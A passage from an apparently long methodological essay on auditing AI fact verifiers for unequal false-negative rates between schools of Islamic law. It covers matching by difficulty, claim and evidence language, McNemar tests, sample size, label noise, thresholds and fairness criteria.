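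A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee equal treatment at every difficulty level. In the earlier example based on Heckman's argument, the minority school's error rate was 9 points higher on easy claims and 9 points lower on hard ones. With equal numbers of claims in each group, those gaps cancel and the ratio is 1. The auditor should also publish the gap at each difficulty level.

The levels also have to capture the right kind of difficulty. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used the Mantel-Haenszel method to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a test of whether language models refuse harmful requests. After they matched the models by overall tendency to refuse, the two developers' models still seemed to differ on a handful of requests. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models by tendency to refuse the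 same kind of request, although they caution that real differences may remain.

Two claims can both be "hard" for different reasons. If the hard majority claims mostly contain negations and the hard minority claims mostly contain exceptions, using a single "hard" category may leave a false gap in "unsupported" rates. Finer categories would separate these claims, but each would contain few of them. Splitting each of the five sources of difficulty into low and high gives 32 combinations, so 400 claims per school would leave an average of 12.5 in each.

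### Rating difficulty without the verifier

The auditor gives two groups of claims to one verifier, and has to match the claims by difficulty. This reverses the setup for checking an exam question, where designers give one question to two groups of students and match the students by ability.

It would be a mistake to estimate a claim's difficulty from the verifier's own results. *DecomposeRL* (2026) does something close to this to select training examples. It scores claims by how confidently an existing verifier, MiniCheck-7B, picks the correct label, and keeps those between 0.3 and 0.8. That is a reasonable way to find claims a model can learn from.

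In an audit, the same method would hide the bias. Suppose a verifier accepts claims that score at least 0.5 but subtracts 0.2 from any claim containing "Maliki". A Maliki claim that should score 0.6 gets 0.4, and the auditor compares it with Shafi'i claims that also got 0.4. The verifier rejects them all, so the auditor finds no gap at that score. Using a second verifier's scores would avoid this circularity, but the two models may share the same bias if they were trained on similar texts.

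Human ratings of claim difficulty are more reliable if raters don't see the fact-checker's verdict and justification, which could make a hard claim look easy. Annotators for *Think Right, Not More* (2025) saw both when they marked whether a claim had several aspects that needed checking against multiple sources.

For an audit of schools of law, experts could read each claim beside its evidence, with "School A" in place of the school's name, and count the assertions, negations, exceptions and inference steps. A program could measure how many words the claim shares with the evidence. The experts may still recognise a school from its vocabulary, so the auditor can ask them afterwards to guess the school. Different people need to judge whether the claims are correct, because they have to know which school each claim names.

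### The total gap and the gap at equal evidence

Now suppose the "easy" claims in the table are those with a page in the verifier's collection that states the ruling outright, and the "hard" claims are those without one. The majority school has such a page for 300 of its 400 claims, and the minority school for only 100. Every number stays the same, including the odds ratio of 1.

This time the 15-point gap is real. People who ask about the smaller school get more wrong verdicts because fewer of its texts are available. Matching on text availability would hide the gap.

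So the auditor needs two figures. The *total gap* is the difference between the two schools' "unsupported" rates when the verifier uses whatever evidence exists for each. The *gap at equal evidence* is the difference when the verifier has equally good evidence for both. In this version of the example, the total gap is 15 points and the gap at equal evidence is zero, which suggests that adding texts would help more than retraining the judge. If both were 15 points, adding texts would probably not help.

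No statistic can tell the auditor which factors to adjust for, since the two versions of the table are numerically identical. The answer depends on where the difficulty comes from:

| Source of difficulty | For the total gap | For the gap at equal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions, negations and exceptions in the claim | Match | Match |
| Inference steps and distance in wording from the evidence | Leave as they are | Match |
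| Number of available texts | Leave as it is | Supply equally good evidence |
| Language of the evidence | Leave as it is | Match |

The auditor chooses the form of each claim, so any difference in form between schools of Islamic law is an artifact of the audit. The number of inference steps needed to check a claim, and how closely its wording matches the source, depend partly on which texts have been digitised. If the only searchable Maliki text is a medieval manual, for example, a verifier has to make more inferences than it would with a modern summary. But if one school's law contains more exceptions than another's, claims matched for exceptions won't reflect what people ask about that school, so the auditor should also publish the unadjusted rates.

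Matching claims by the number of pages that discuss them is a poor way to equalise evidence, because a small school's ruling discussed on as many pages as a large school's is probably unusually famous. A fixed-evidence test equalises evidence more directly.

No published study appears to report both gaps for schools of thought. The nearest work, *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), compares languages instead. *AfrIFact* covers more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, and tests search, the selection of evidence sentences and the final verdict separately. For the health claims, human translators had translated the same World Health Organization articles into every language, so each language had the same documents.

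Even with equal documents, the best system for picking evidence sentences from an article scored 0.79 in English (1 is a perfect ranking) and 0.54 in Swahili, the highest score among the African languages. An auditor who gives two schools the same number of texts therefore can't assume that the verifier will find the relevant passages equally well.

At the verdict stage, equal accuracy across languages can also be misleading. One model, AfriqueQwen-14B, initially labelled about 33% of the health claims correctly in both English and Twi, a language of Ghana, which is no better than guessing among the three possible labels. After training on the task, and with the evidence supplied, it reached 65% in English and 45% in Twi. The untrained model had shown no gap only because it could not do the task in either language. Azime and colleagues did not run the three stages as one system, so their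 results don't measure the total gap across all three.

### Crossing claim language with evidence language

The evidence for an English claim about Maliki law may be an Arabic manual or a French web page. To separate the effects of claim language and evidence language, the auditor can write each claim in English and Arabic and pair each version once with English evidence and once with Arabic evidence. With two schools, this gives eight conditions. If a gap between the schools remains when every claim and passage is in English, a difference in language can't explain it.

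Translating the claim and evidence together isn't enough to show how the claim's language affects the verdict. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) compares English questions and evidence with translated versions of both, and notes that the results can't isolate the effect of the question's language.

The language of the instructions can also affect a model's results. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) tested six models on claim matching rather than verification. The models had to decide whether a social media post matched a claim that fact-checkers had already examined. When the prompt was only a simple question, Qwen3 14B scored 9 points lower on average in the post's language than in English. Gemma3 27B, given a description of the task, scored 11 points higher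 in the post's language. An auditor should therefore keep the instructions in one language or test the effect of changing the language separately.

Translation can also change a claim's difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for differential item functioning in translated maths problems and general-knowledge questions, using answers from more than 100 language models. They couldn't match the models by ability in the usual way, because the same models answered every version and language affected their performance. Instead, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as a fixed reference. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, they found that 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the general-knowledge questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English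 version. These are not verification tasks, but the results are a good reason for the experts in a verifier audit to rate the English and Arabic versions of each claim separately.

Back-translation is a useful check on meaning. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates the Arabic claim back into English, and the auditor compares the two English versions. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) automates the comparison with a score based largely on shared strings of letters. Neither method catches every error. For example, "obligatory" could be translated as *wajib* and then back as "obligatory", even though *wajib* means something weaker in Hanafi law than in Shafi'i law. A reader trained in the relevant school of law still has to approve the Arabic.

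Names need a separate test because translators usually transliterate them, and spellings vary. "Shafi'i" also appears in English as "Shafii" and "Shafei", and Malay texts often use "Hambali" for "Hanbali". A search that ranks passages by shared words may miss a variant, and some schools' names have more variants than others. The auditor can submit the same claim with the name in each common spelling and in Arabic script. Any change in the verdict is then due to the spelling rather than the school.

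### What the language experiments found

In *ORBIT*, Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026) tested small multimodal models, which judge a claim against both a text and an image. They used Google's translation service to translate 2,442 English test claims and their text evidence into eight other languages. Each model then judged the claims in all 81 pairings of nine claim languages with nine evidence languages, while the images stayed the same.

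The results for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, show the pattern at its most severe. The figures are the percentages of claims that each model labelled correctly as supported, refuted or "not enough information":

| Model | Both in English | English claim, Tigrinya evidence | Tigrinya claim, English evidence | Both in Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 55.0 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 |
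| Gemma 4 E2B | 48.1 | 35.3 | 43.2 | 36.9 |
| LFM2-VL 3B | 46.8 | 30.7 | 37.3 | 27.2 |

Trieu and colleagues conclude that the evidence language is the main cause of the losses. The Gemma results fit this well, since Gemma lost 13 points with Tigrinya evidence and only 5 with Tigrinya claims. The difference was much smaller for Qwen, which lost 18 points with Tigrinya evidence and 15 with Tigrinya claims. Guessing would get about a third of the claims right, so the two losses can't simply add up when the claim and the evidence are both in Tigrinya.

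Some of the loss may come from the translations. When a language model rated how well they preserved the English meaning, the Māori claims averaged 88 out of 100, the longer Māori evidence passages 77, and the Japanese evidence 90. Poor translation could therefore make evidence language seem more important than it is. The accuracy figures also combine three labels, so they don't show how often a model rejected correct claims. Trieu and colleagues note that large proprietary models are less affected by changes of language, so verifiers built on such models may lose less accuracy.

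Even a moderate loss of accuracy could distort an audit that compares schools of Islamic law. With English claims, Qwen's accuracy was 7 points lower on Javanese evidence than on English evidence. Most Muslims in Java follow the Shafi'i school, so an auditor might check Shafi'i claims against Javanese texts and Hanafi claims against English ones. The auditor could then find a gap of similar size and wrongly attribute it to the schools' names.

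*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small text-only models as verifiers, with evidence supplied. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% on English claims and 18% on Romanian ones. These figures can't isolate the effect of language, because each language had a different set of 190 claims and a different mix of labels. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on X-Fact, a 25-language dataset with the same problem.

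In a better-controlled comparison, Shah also machine-translated the Romanian claims into English, which raised Llama's score from 18% to 51%. Differences between claims can't explain that rise. Shah attributes the remaining gap from 80% partly to meaning lost in translation, but the English claims may also have been easier. None of the claims had the label "supported", so the study measures how well the models recognise false or unproven claims and doesn't give a false-negative rate.

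The language of a claim can affect a model's verdict even when the model is given no evidence. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge 1,500 claims from memory in eight languages. They measured how often a model would score a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, results were 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages, but Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations reached 0.871 in Arabic, so the model apparently represented which claims were true but did not use this in its answers. A verifier that depends on such a model might reject an Arabic claim for reasons unrelated to the school or the evidence. The models that Atif and colleagues tested on FiqhQA also did worse in Arabic than in English.

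da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, varied only the language of the evidence. Five models read articles published by the Jehovah's Witnesses in 18 languages and answered English questions about them in English. Human translators had produced every version, which makes translation error a less likely explanation than in *ORBIT*. On the harder open-ended questions, the models' answers matched the reference answers about 17% less well when the article was in a language other than English. This was a test of reading comprehension, so the percentage isn't a verifier's error rate.

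The loss was largest on questions that required extracting or reorganising stated facts and smaller on those that required the broadest understanding of an article, so it did not grow steadily with difficulty. Checking what a manual says about a ruling is often closer to the first kind of task. Easy claims may therefore also show language effects, so an auditor should include both easy and hard claims in every combination of claim and evidence language.

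## Comparing false-negative rates

With matched claims and reference labels in hand, an auditor can compare the two error rates and ask how much of the difference to believe. Take an invented audit of 400 matched pairs, each with one claim about a majority school and one about a minority school. Qualified readers have confirmed all 800 claims, so every "unsupported" verdict counts as a false negative. The invented verdicts fall into four groups:

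| | Minority claim marked supported | Minority claim marked unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Majority claim marked supported | 276 | 60 |
| Majority claim marked unsupported | 24 | 40 |

The verifier rejects 100 of the 400 minority claims (60 + 40) and 64 of the 400 majority claims (24 + 40). Its false-negative rates are therefore 25% and 16%, a gap of 9 percentage points.

### Could the gap be chance?

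McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 84 *discordant* pairs, in which the two verdicts differ. The other 316 pairs have the same result for both schools, so they aren't evidence of a difference in either direction.

If the verifier treated the schools alike, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go against either school, like the toss of a fair coin. The expected count against the minority school would be 42, with a standard deviation of √84 ÷ 2, or about 4.6. The actual count of 60 is 3.9 standard deviations higher. Write *b* for the pairs in which only the minority claim fails and *c* for those in which only the majority claim fails. The square of that distance then simplifies to

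χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 24)² ÷ 84 ≈ 15.4

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of audits, and a value of 15.4 or more in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

The test doesn't show how large the gap is likely to be. For that, the auditor needs its standard error:

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(84 − 3.24) ÷ 400 ≈ 2.25 percentage points

The 95% interval is 9 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.6 to 13.4 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the claims as two separate samples would give a wider interval, 3.4 to 14.6 points.

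In a small audit, the version of the test can determine whether a difference counts as significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost one. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.033, below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but an "exact" version based on coin-toss probabilities gives 0.053. The exact version is more cautious than necessary, raising false alarms only about 2% of the time on average across 9,595 artificial scenarios with no real difference. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it detected real differences almost as well as the ordinary formula.

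No version of the test has much power when there are few discordant pairs. Pavlíček and colleagues, who used the exact test to compare search methods, note that ten discordant claims must split at least 9 to 1 for the result to be significant. If an audit that small finds no significant gap, that is weak evidence that the verifier treats the schools equally.

### How many pairs are enough?

An auditor should choose the number of pairs before running the verifier. The number depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and the share of pairs likely to be discordant, ψ:

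*n* = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, so the audit will detect a real gap of size δ four times out of five. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two diagnostic tests, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi.

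If 20% of pairs are discordant, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 626 pairs, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,740. A slightly simpler formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives about 620 pairs for the 5-point gap. An audit of 120 pairs could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more, which is larger than the gap in the example. Even if each of the 271 original questions in IslamicLegalBench yielded a matched pair, the smallest reliably detectable gap would be about 8 points.

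Close matching reduces the number of pairs needed. If only 10% of pairs were discordant, 312 pairs would be enough to detect a 5-point gap. The auditor can estimate the discordant share from a pilot of perhaps 50 pairs, though an estimate from so few will be rough.

Users of standard software can easily underestimate the sample size for a paired study. Kotawala shows that two popular power calculators and a standard textbook formula give the sample size for each group in an unpaired study. If users then try to adjust for pairing by multiplying that figure by one minus the correlation between paired results, they get about half the number of pairs they need. In one worked example, they get 515 pairs instead of 1,028.

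### Claims that share a topic, and runs that disagree

McNemar's test treats the 400 pairs as independent, but pairs on the same topic often rely on the same source and so tend to fail together.

If each topic has *m* pairs, and the differences between paired verdicts have a correlation of ρ within a topic, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the 400 pairs come from 40 topics with ten pairs each, and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so they provide about as much information as 210 independent pairs. The interval widens from 4.6–13.4 points to 2.9–15.1.

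Simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) suggest that the effect can be larger. Standard errors that allowed for related questions were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times those that ignored them. Those figures are for one model's average score. The effect should usually be smaller for a gap between paired claims, because a topic that is hard for both schools affects both rates and cancels out. The cancellation is not complete, though. Kotawala examined the top ten language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to reliably separate 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs of models. Grouping the questions by subject raised that number to 6.

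The easiest remedy is to resample whole topics. A program draws 40 topics at random from the 40 in the audit, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Pavlíček and colleagues resample families of related claims in the same way, which is appropriate because 100 of their claims came from only 43 families.

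A *mixed-effects model* is more flexible. For a verifier audit it might take this form:

log-odds of rejection = baseline + α × (minority claim) + topic + topic × (minority claim) + pair

Here α measures the difference between the schools. The topic term lets some topics be harder for both schools, the next term lets the gap vary by topic, and the pair term lets some rulings be harder than others. The model can also include difficulty ratings and the language of the evidence, and it can use unpaired claims. Because α is in log-odds, the auditor should convert it to percentage points before publishing it.

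Leaving out a term can make the interval too wide or too narrow. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models using a related statistical model that at first included an effect for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of the difference between two language models was 0.0157. Adding the question effect reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test. Without its pair term, a verifier audit would similarly lose much of the precision gained by matching. Omitting the topic × minority term is more dangerous, since the interval will be too narrow if the gap varies by topic. These statistical models can also give wrong estimates on yes-or-no data without warning. In one early fit by Mandujano Reyes, the estimated clustering was zero even though the data were simulated to contain it, so the resampled interval is a useful check.

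Verdicts can also change when the same audit is run again. Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge the same 293 requests twice, with its randomness setting at zero, and 20 verdicts changed, 11 of them from right to wrong or wrong to right. At that rate, rerunning the invented audit would change whether about 30 of its 800 verdicts were correct. Random changes like these don't favour any school, but they add discordant pairs and so widen the interval.

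Running each claim several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it doesn't add new claims. An auditor who ran every pair five times and counted the results as 2,000 pairs would report an interval of roughly 7 to 11 points without having tested any more rulings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, avoids this by grouping repeated samples of the same item. The runs should also take place on different days or after server restarts. In one test by Pavlíček and colleagues, two runs agreed on all 293 claims but differed from an earlier run on 32 of them.

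### More than two schools

An audit of all four Sunni schools involves six pairwise comparisons, which raises the risk of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.0083. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the correction reduced the chance of any false alarm from 19% to 4%.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real gaps. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 6, the next with 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.0001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only one gap is significant under Bonferroni, but three are under Holm.

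The correction has to include every comparison the auditor ran, including unpublished ones. Of 15 comparisons between the six language models, Mandujano Reyes found five with p-values below 0.05, but only three remained significant after either correction. The p-value in the 400-pair example is below 0.0001, so that result would remain significant after a correction for six tests, provided the pairs were independent.

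### When the reference labels are wrong

So far the example has treated the readers as infallible, but their mistakes can also create a gap.

Imagine a verifier that treats both schools identically, with a true false-negative rate of 16% and a specificity of 92%. The readers wrongly label some false claims "supported". These make up 5% of the "supported" labels for the minority school and 1% for the majority school. The verifier rejects most of these false claims, as it should, and the audit counts each rejection as an error. If *e* is the share of "supported" labels that are wrong, then

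observed FNR = (1 − *e*) × FNR + *e* × Spec

Minority: 0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 92% = 19.8%

Majority: 0.99 × 16% + 0.01 × 92% ≈ 16.8%

The audit reports a 3-point gap that doesn't exist. A verifier with higher specificity would seem even more biased, because it would correctly return "unsupported" for more of the claims that readers mislabeled "supported".

To correct for this, the auditor draws a random subsample of the "supported" claims about each school and has more senior specialists check them again, without seeing the verdicts. The share they overturn is an estimate of *e*, and rearranging the formula gives

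FNR = (observed FNR − *e* × Spec) ÷ (1 − *e*)

Applying the correction to the 400 pairs, with the same label errors and specificity, lowers the minority rate from 25% to 21.5% and the majority rate from 16% to 15.2%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 6.2.

That figure is uncertain. If the specialists overturned 5 of 100 minority labels, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, which alone would put the corrected gap between about 1 and 8 points. The formula also assumes that the verifier rejects 92% of the mislabelled claims, the same rate as for other false claims. It probably rejects fewer, because these claims were hard enough to fool trained readers.

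It is better to have the specialists review every "supported" claim that the verifier rejected (164 in the example), mixed with a random sample of those it accepted. They can then remove the rejections that were counted as errors only because the claim was mislabeled, and use the sample to estimate how many accepted claims are also mislabeled. Since rejected and accepted claims had different chances of selection, the sampled accepted claims must be weighted to represent all the accepted claims. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where error rates from a convenient set of examples can make a correction wrong, while a properly weighted random subsample gives the rates that the correction needs.

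Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured how much unequal labelling errors can distort a comparison. Six language models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer, rather than a fact verifier, flagged answers that made unsupported claims. It flagged answers 9.3 points more often after a prompt expressing confidence in the models' knowledge than after a neutral one. When another language model relabelled the same 300 matched cases, the difference fell to 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had looked reliable overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.916. No human checked the labels, so the study shows more clearly that the choice of labeller matters than which labeller was right.

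Crayton also tried a formula-based correction on another comparison, with 48 checked answers per prompt. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. Relabelling the matched cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8. In a verifier audit too, checking the pairs themselves is likely to be more useful than estimating an error rate from a small separate sample.

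If no specialists are available, the auditor can still calculate what rate of label errors would explain the gap. In the 400-pair example, with 1% of majority labels wrong, the gap disappears only if about 13% of minority labels are wrong. That would be high compared with IslamicMMLU, where an expert approved 207 of 213 questions. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Under most of the label errors it considered, the true disparities between Black and white defendants would have been larger than the observed ones, so label errors can also hide a gap.

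### Specificity and the verifier's threshold

If a verifier accepts claims that score above a threshold, raising the threshold makes it reject more claims, both right and wrong. This also changes the gap in false-negative rates between majority and minority positions, even though the verifier is no better or worse at judging claims.

Suppose the scores in the invented audit follow bell curves of equal width, and specificity at the current threshold is 92% for both schools. The table shows what happens if the developer moves the threshold by one standard deviation in either direction.

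| Threshold | Majority FNR | Minority FNR | Gap (percentage points) | Specificity, both schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.3% | 4.7% | 2.4 | 65.7% |
| Current | 16% | 25% | 9 | 92% |
| Strict | 50.2% | 62.8% | 12.5 | 99.2% |

A developer could report that the gap had fallen from 9 points to 2.4 without having improved the verifier. It would now accept about a third of false claims, and readers could see this only in the specificity column. Real verifiers differ this much in strictness. Goo and colleagues found specificities from 54% to 97% on one set of scientific claims. An auditor with access to the scores should publish both error rates at several thresholds.

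Specificity also helps explain a gap in false-negative rates. In the example, correct minority claims score 0.32 standard deviations lower than correct majority claims. If false minority claims also scored 0.32 lower than false majority claims, minority specificity would be about 96%, and the verifier would separate correct claims from false ones equally well for both schools. It would in effect be applying a stricter threshold to minority claims, and lowering their threshold would equalise both error rates across the schools. But specificity in the example is 92% for both schools, so the verifier is worse at separating correct minority claims from false ones. Lowering the minority threshold until the false-negative rates matched would cut minority specificity to about 86%.

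### Equal opportunity and its rivals

A zero gap corresponds to the algorithmic fairness standard that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call *equal opportunity* in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The standard applies to decisions with a favourable outcome, such as getting a loan. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group should get one. For a verifier, "supported" is the favourable verdict, so the same share of correct claims about each school should receive it.

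Three other criteria are alternatives to this one. *Equalized odds*, also from Hardt and colleagues, requires equal specificity as well. *Statistical parity* requires the verifier to mark the same share of each school's claims unsupported, whether or not the claims are right. *Predictive parity* requires a "supported" verdict to be correct equally often for both schools.

Suppose a developer has fixed the verifier so that it has a 16% false-negative rate and 92% specificity for both schools. In everyday use, 80% of the majority claims it receives are correct, compared with 50% of the minority claims.

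| Criterion | Quantity compared | Majority | Minority | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | False-negative rate | 16% | 16% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | False-negative rate and specificity | 16% and 92% | 16% and 92% | Yes |
| Statistical parity | Share of all claims marked unsupported | 31% | 54% | No |
| Predictive parity | Share of "supported" verdicts that are right | 97.7% | 91.3% | No |

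Statistical parity is a poor standard here, because even a perfect verifier would fail it. Hardt and colleagues add that a bank could meet it unfairly by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages matched. This could easily happen where the bank has little data on the second group. A verifier could likewise accept the right claims about a well-documented school and random claims about a small one. Requiring equalized odds as well is even worse, because if the share of correct claims differs between the schools, both standards can hold only when the verifier rejects correct claims at the same rate as false ones. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that this amounts to random selection.

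Predictive parity is a more serious rival, since a reader who sees "supported" wants to know how far to trust it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proved that it conflicts with equal error rates when groups have different *base rates*, here the shares of claims that are correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the identity behind the proof. With π for the base rate and PPV for the share of "supported" verdicts that are right, it becomes

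1 − Spec = (π ÷ (1 − π)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

To match the majority school's 97.7% while keeping a false-negative rate of 16%, the verifier would need a specificity of 98% on minority claims, compared with 92% on majority claims, so it would have to treat false claims about the two schools differently.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. Unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, three conditions can't all hold: a given score means the same probability in each group, the correct members of each group have the same average score, and so do the incorrect members. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict. Critics showed that its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants, and defenders replied that a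 given score meant the same risk for both.

A defender of a verifier could similarly argue that, if its scores are accurate probabilities and it uses one threshold for everyone, a gap in false-negative rates may reflect only how the scores are distributed in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that differences in error rates are hard to interpret for this reason. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% have false-negative rates of 28% and 53%, even though the score is accurate and the threshold is the same for both.

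The argument is weaker for attributed claims than for criminal defendants, because what a school holds can be settled by checking its manual, while nobody can know whether a defendant will reoffend. A verifier that reads the manual correctly comes close to the perfect prediction that removes the conflict. If it is given the decisive passage and still rejects a correct Maliki claim because claims about Malikis are often wrong, it is using a group average instead of the evidence. Equal opportunity is therefore the natural main criterion for this audit, with specificity reported beside it and predictive parity as a guide for readers.

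### Who is harmed by each error?

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, analyse the harms of systems that flag false posts on social media. They report no experiments of their own. They use "false positive" to mean a correct claim that the system flags as false.

Flagging a true claim as unsupported harms the person who posted it. A warning label makes the post less credible, and repeated labels can damage the person's reputation. If the platform removes the post, readers also lose accurate information. Neumann and colleagues argue that the harm is greater when the post is about the poster's own group, as when a Maliki explains Maliki law. The opposite error, letting a false claim through, harms the readers it misleads and the people it misrepresents.

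Both kinds of error can therefore harm members of a small school. In the earlier example, the developer could remove the 9-point gap by lowering the threshold for minority claims. The verifier would then mark fewer correct statements of Maliki law as unsupported, but it would accept 14% of false ones instead of 8%, and some of those would credit Malikis with rulings they reject.

When a verifier checks a language model's answer, no person posted the claim, so a false rejection mainly harms readers and the school that holds the view. The amount of harm depends on what happens after the verdict. If a specialist reviews every "unsupported" claim, a false rejection takes some of the specialist's time. The false-negative rate matters much more if a program deletes the claim or a training reward penalises it, because readers may then never see the minority view.

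Neumann and colleagues also consider the people who produce the evidence. If an operator restricts the collection to "trusted" sources and leaves out a school's own manuals, it disregards what that school's scholars know. A fixed-evidence test can't detect this exclusion, because the auditor supplies the passage that the collection lacks.

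## How verifiers perform against human labels and each other

The hypothetical verifier in the last section wrongly rejected 16% of correct claims about one school and 25% about the other. Real verifiers differ from each other by far more than this gap, even on identical text. Before comparing schools, an auditor therefore has to know how much of an "unsupported" rate comes from the choice of verifier.

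### Five verifiers on the same citations

Goo and colleagues had four open language models answer questions that draw on several scientific papers. The models worked in a bare setup without retrieval and with the prompts of two published research assistants, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five verifiers then judged whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it.

The most lenient verifier marked about 3% of the citations from the bare setup as unsupported, and the strictest marked roughly 14% to 18%. The research assistants' prompts account for a few points of that range. On the same answers, the highest rate was still three to six times the lowest.

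Nobody labelled these citations by hand, so the true rate is unknown. To measure the verifiers' errors, Goo and colleagues ran the same verifiers on 208 pairs from SciFact, a dataset where people judged whether a passage supports a scientific claim. The passages supported 137 of the claims.

| Verifier | False-negative rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 10% | 54% |
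| OpenScholar's own citation judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring answers | 70% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a model trained to detect logical support | 75% | 97% |

DeBERTa-NLI accepted only 34 of the 137 supported claims. The verifiers differ mostly in how strict they are rather than in how well they distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. The three verifiers that give scores as well as verdicts ranked supported claims above unsupported ones about equally well (0.87 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing).

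The wording of the prompt also affects strictness. On the same 208 pairs, a different prompt raised AttrScore's recall on supported claims from 0.66 to 0.90. On another 802 pairs, that prompt again had higher recall (0.94 against 0.87) but much lower specificity (0.48 against 0.72). An auditor who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the smallest gap between schools could therefore make a verifier look fairer than it is. The audit should use the developer's actual prompt or one that the auditor fixed in advance.

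The verifiers also disagreed about which citations to reject. In a sample of 300 from the research assistants' answers, AttrScore rejected 13 and GPT-4o rejected 20, but only 5 were the same. Goo and colleagues measure agreement on rejections by doubling the overlap and dividing by the two verifiers' total rejections, which here gives 10 ÷ 33, or 0.30. The other two pairings of AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI scored 0.27 and 0.30, while agreement on which citations were supported was 0.90 to 0.96. These estimates are rough because there were so few rejections, but two verifiers with similar overall rejection rates can clearly reject different claims.

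### Why a raw rate is not an error rate

An unsupported rate includes both correct and false rejections. Goo and colleagues' figures suggest that a verifier's error rates measured on a labelled dataset such as SciFact may not be a reliable way to separate the two.

On SciFact, DeBERTa-NLI rejected 75% of supported claims and 97% of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would have rejected at least 75% of the 300 citations, whatever share of them was supported, but it rejected only 18%. GPT-4o would have rejected at least 54% at its SciFact rates, but it rejected 7%. Both must have rejected supported claims far less often on the citations than on SciFact, perhaps because language models writing from a passage tend to stay close to its wording. Goo and colleagues plausibly attribute much of the strict verifiers' higher rejection rates to false rejections, but the SciFact results can't show how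 much of the difference false rejections explain.

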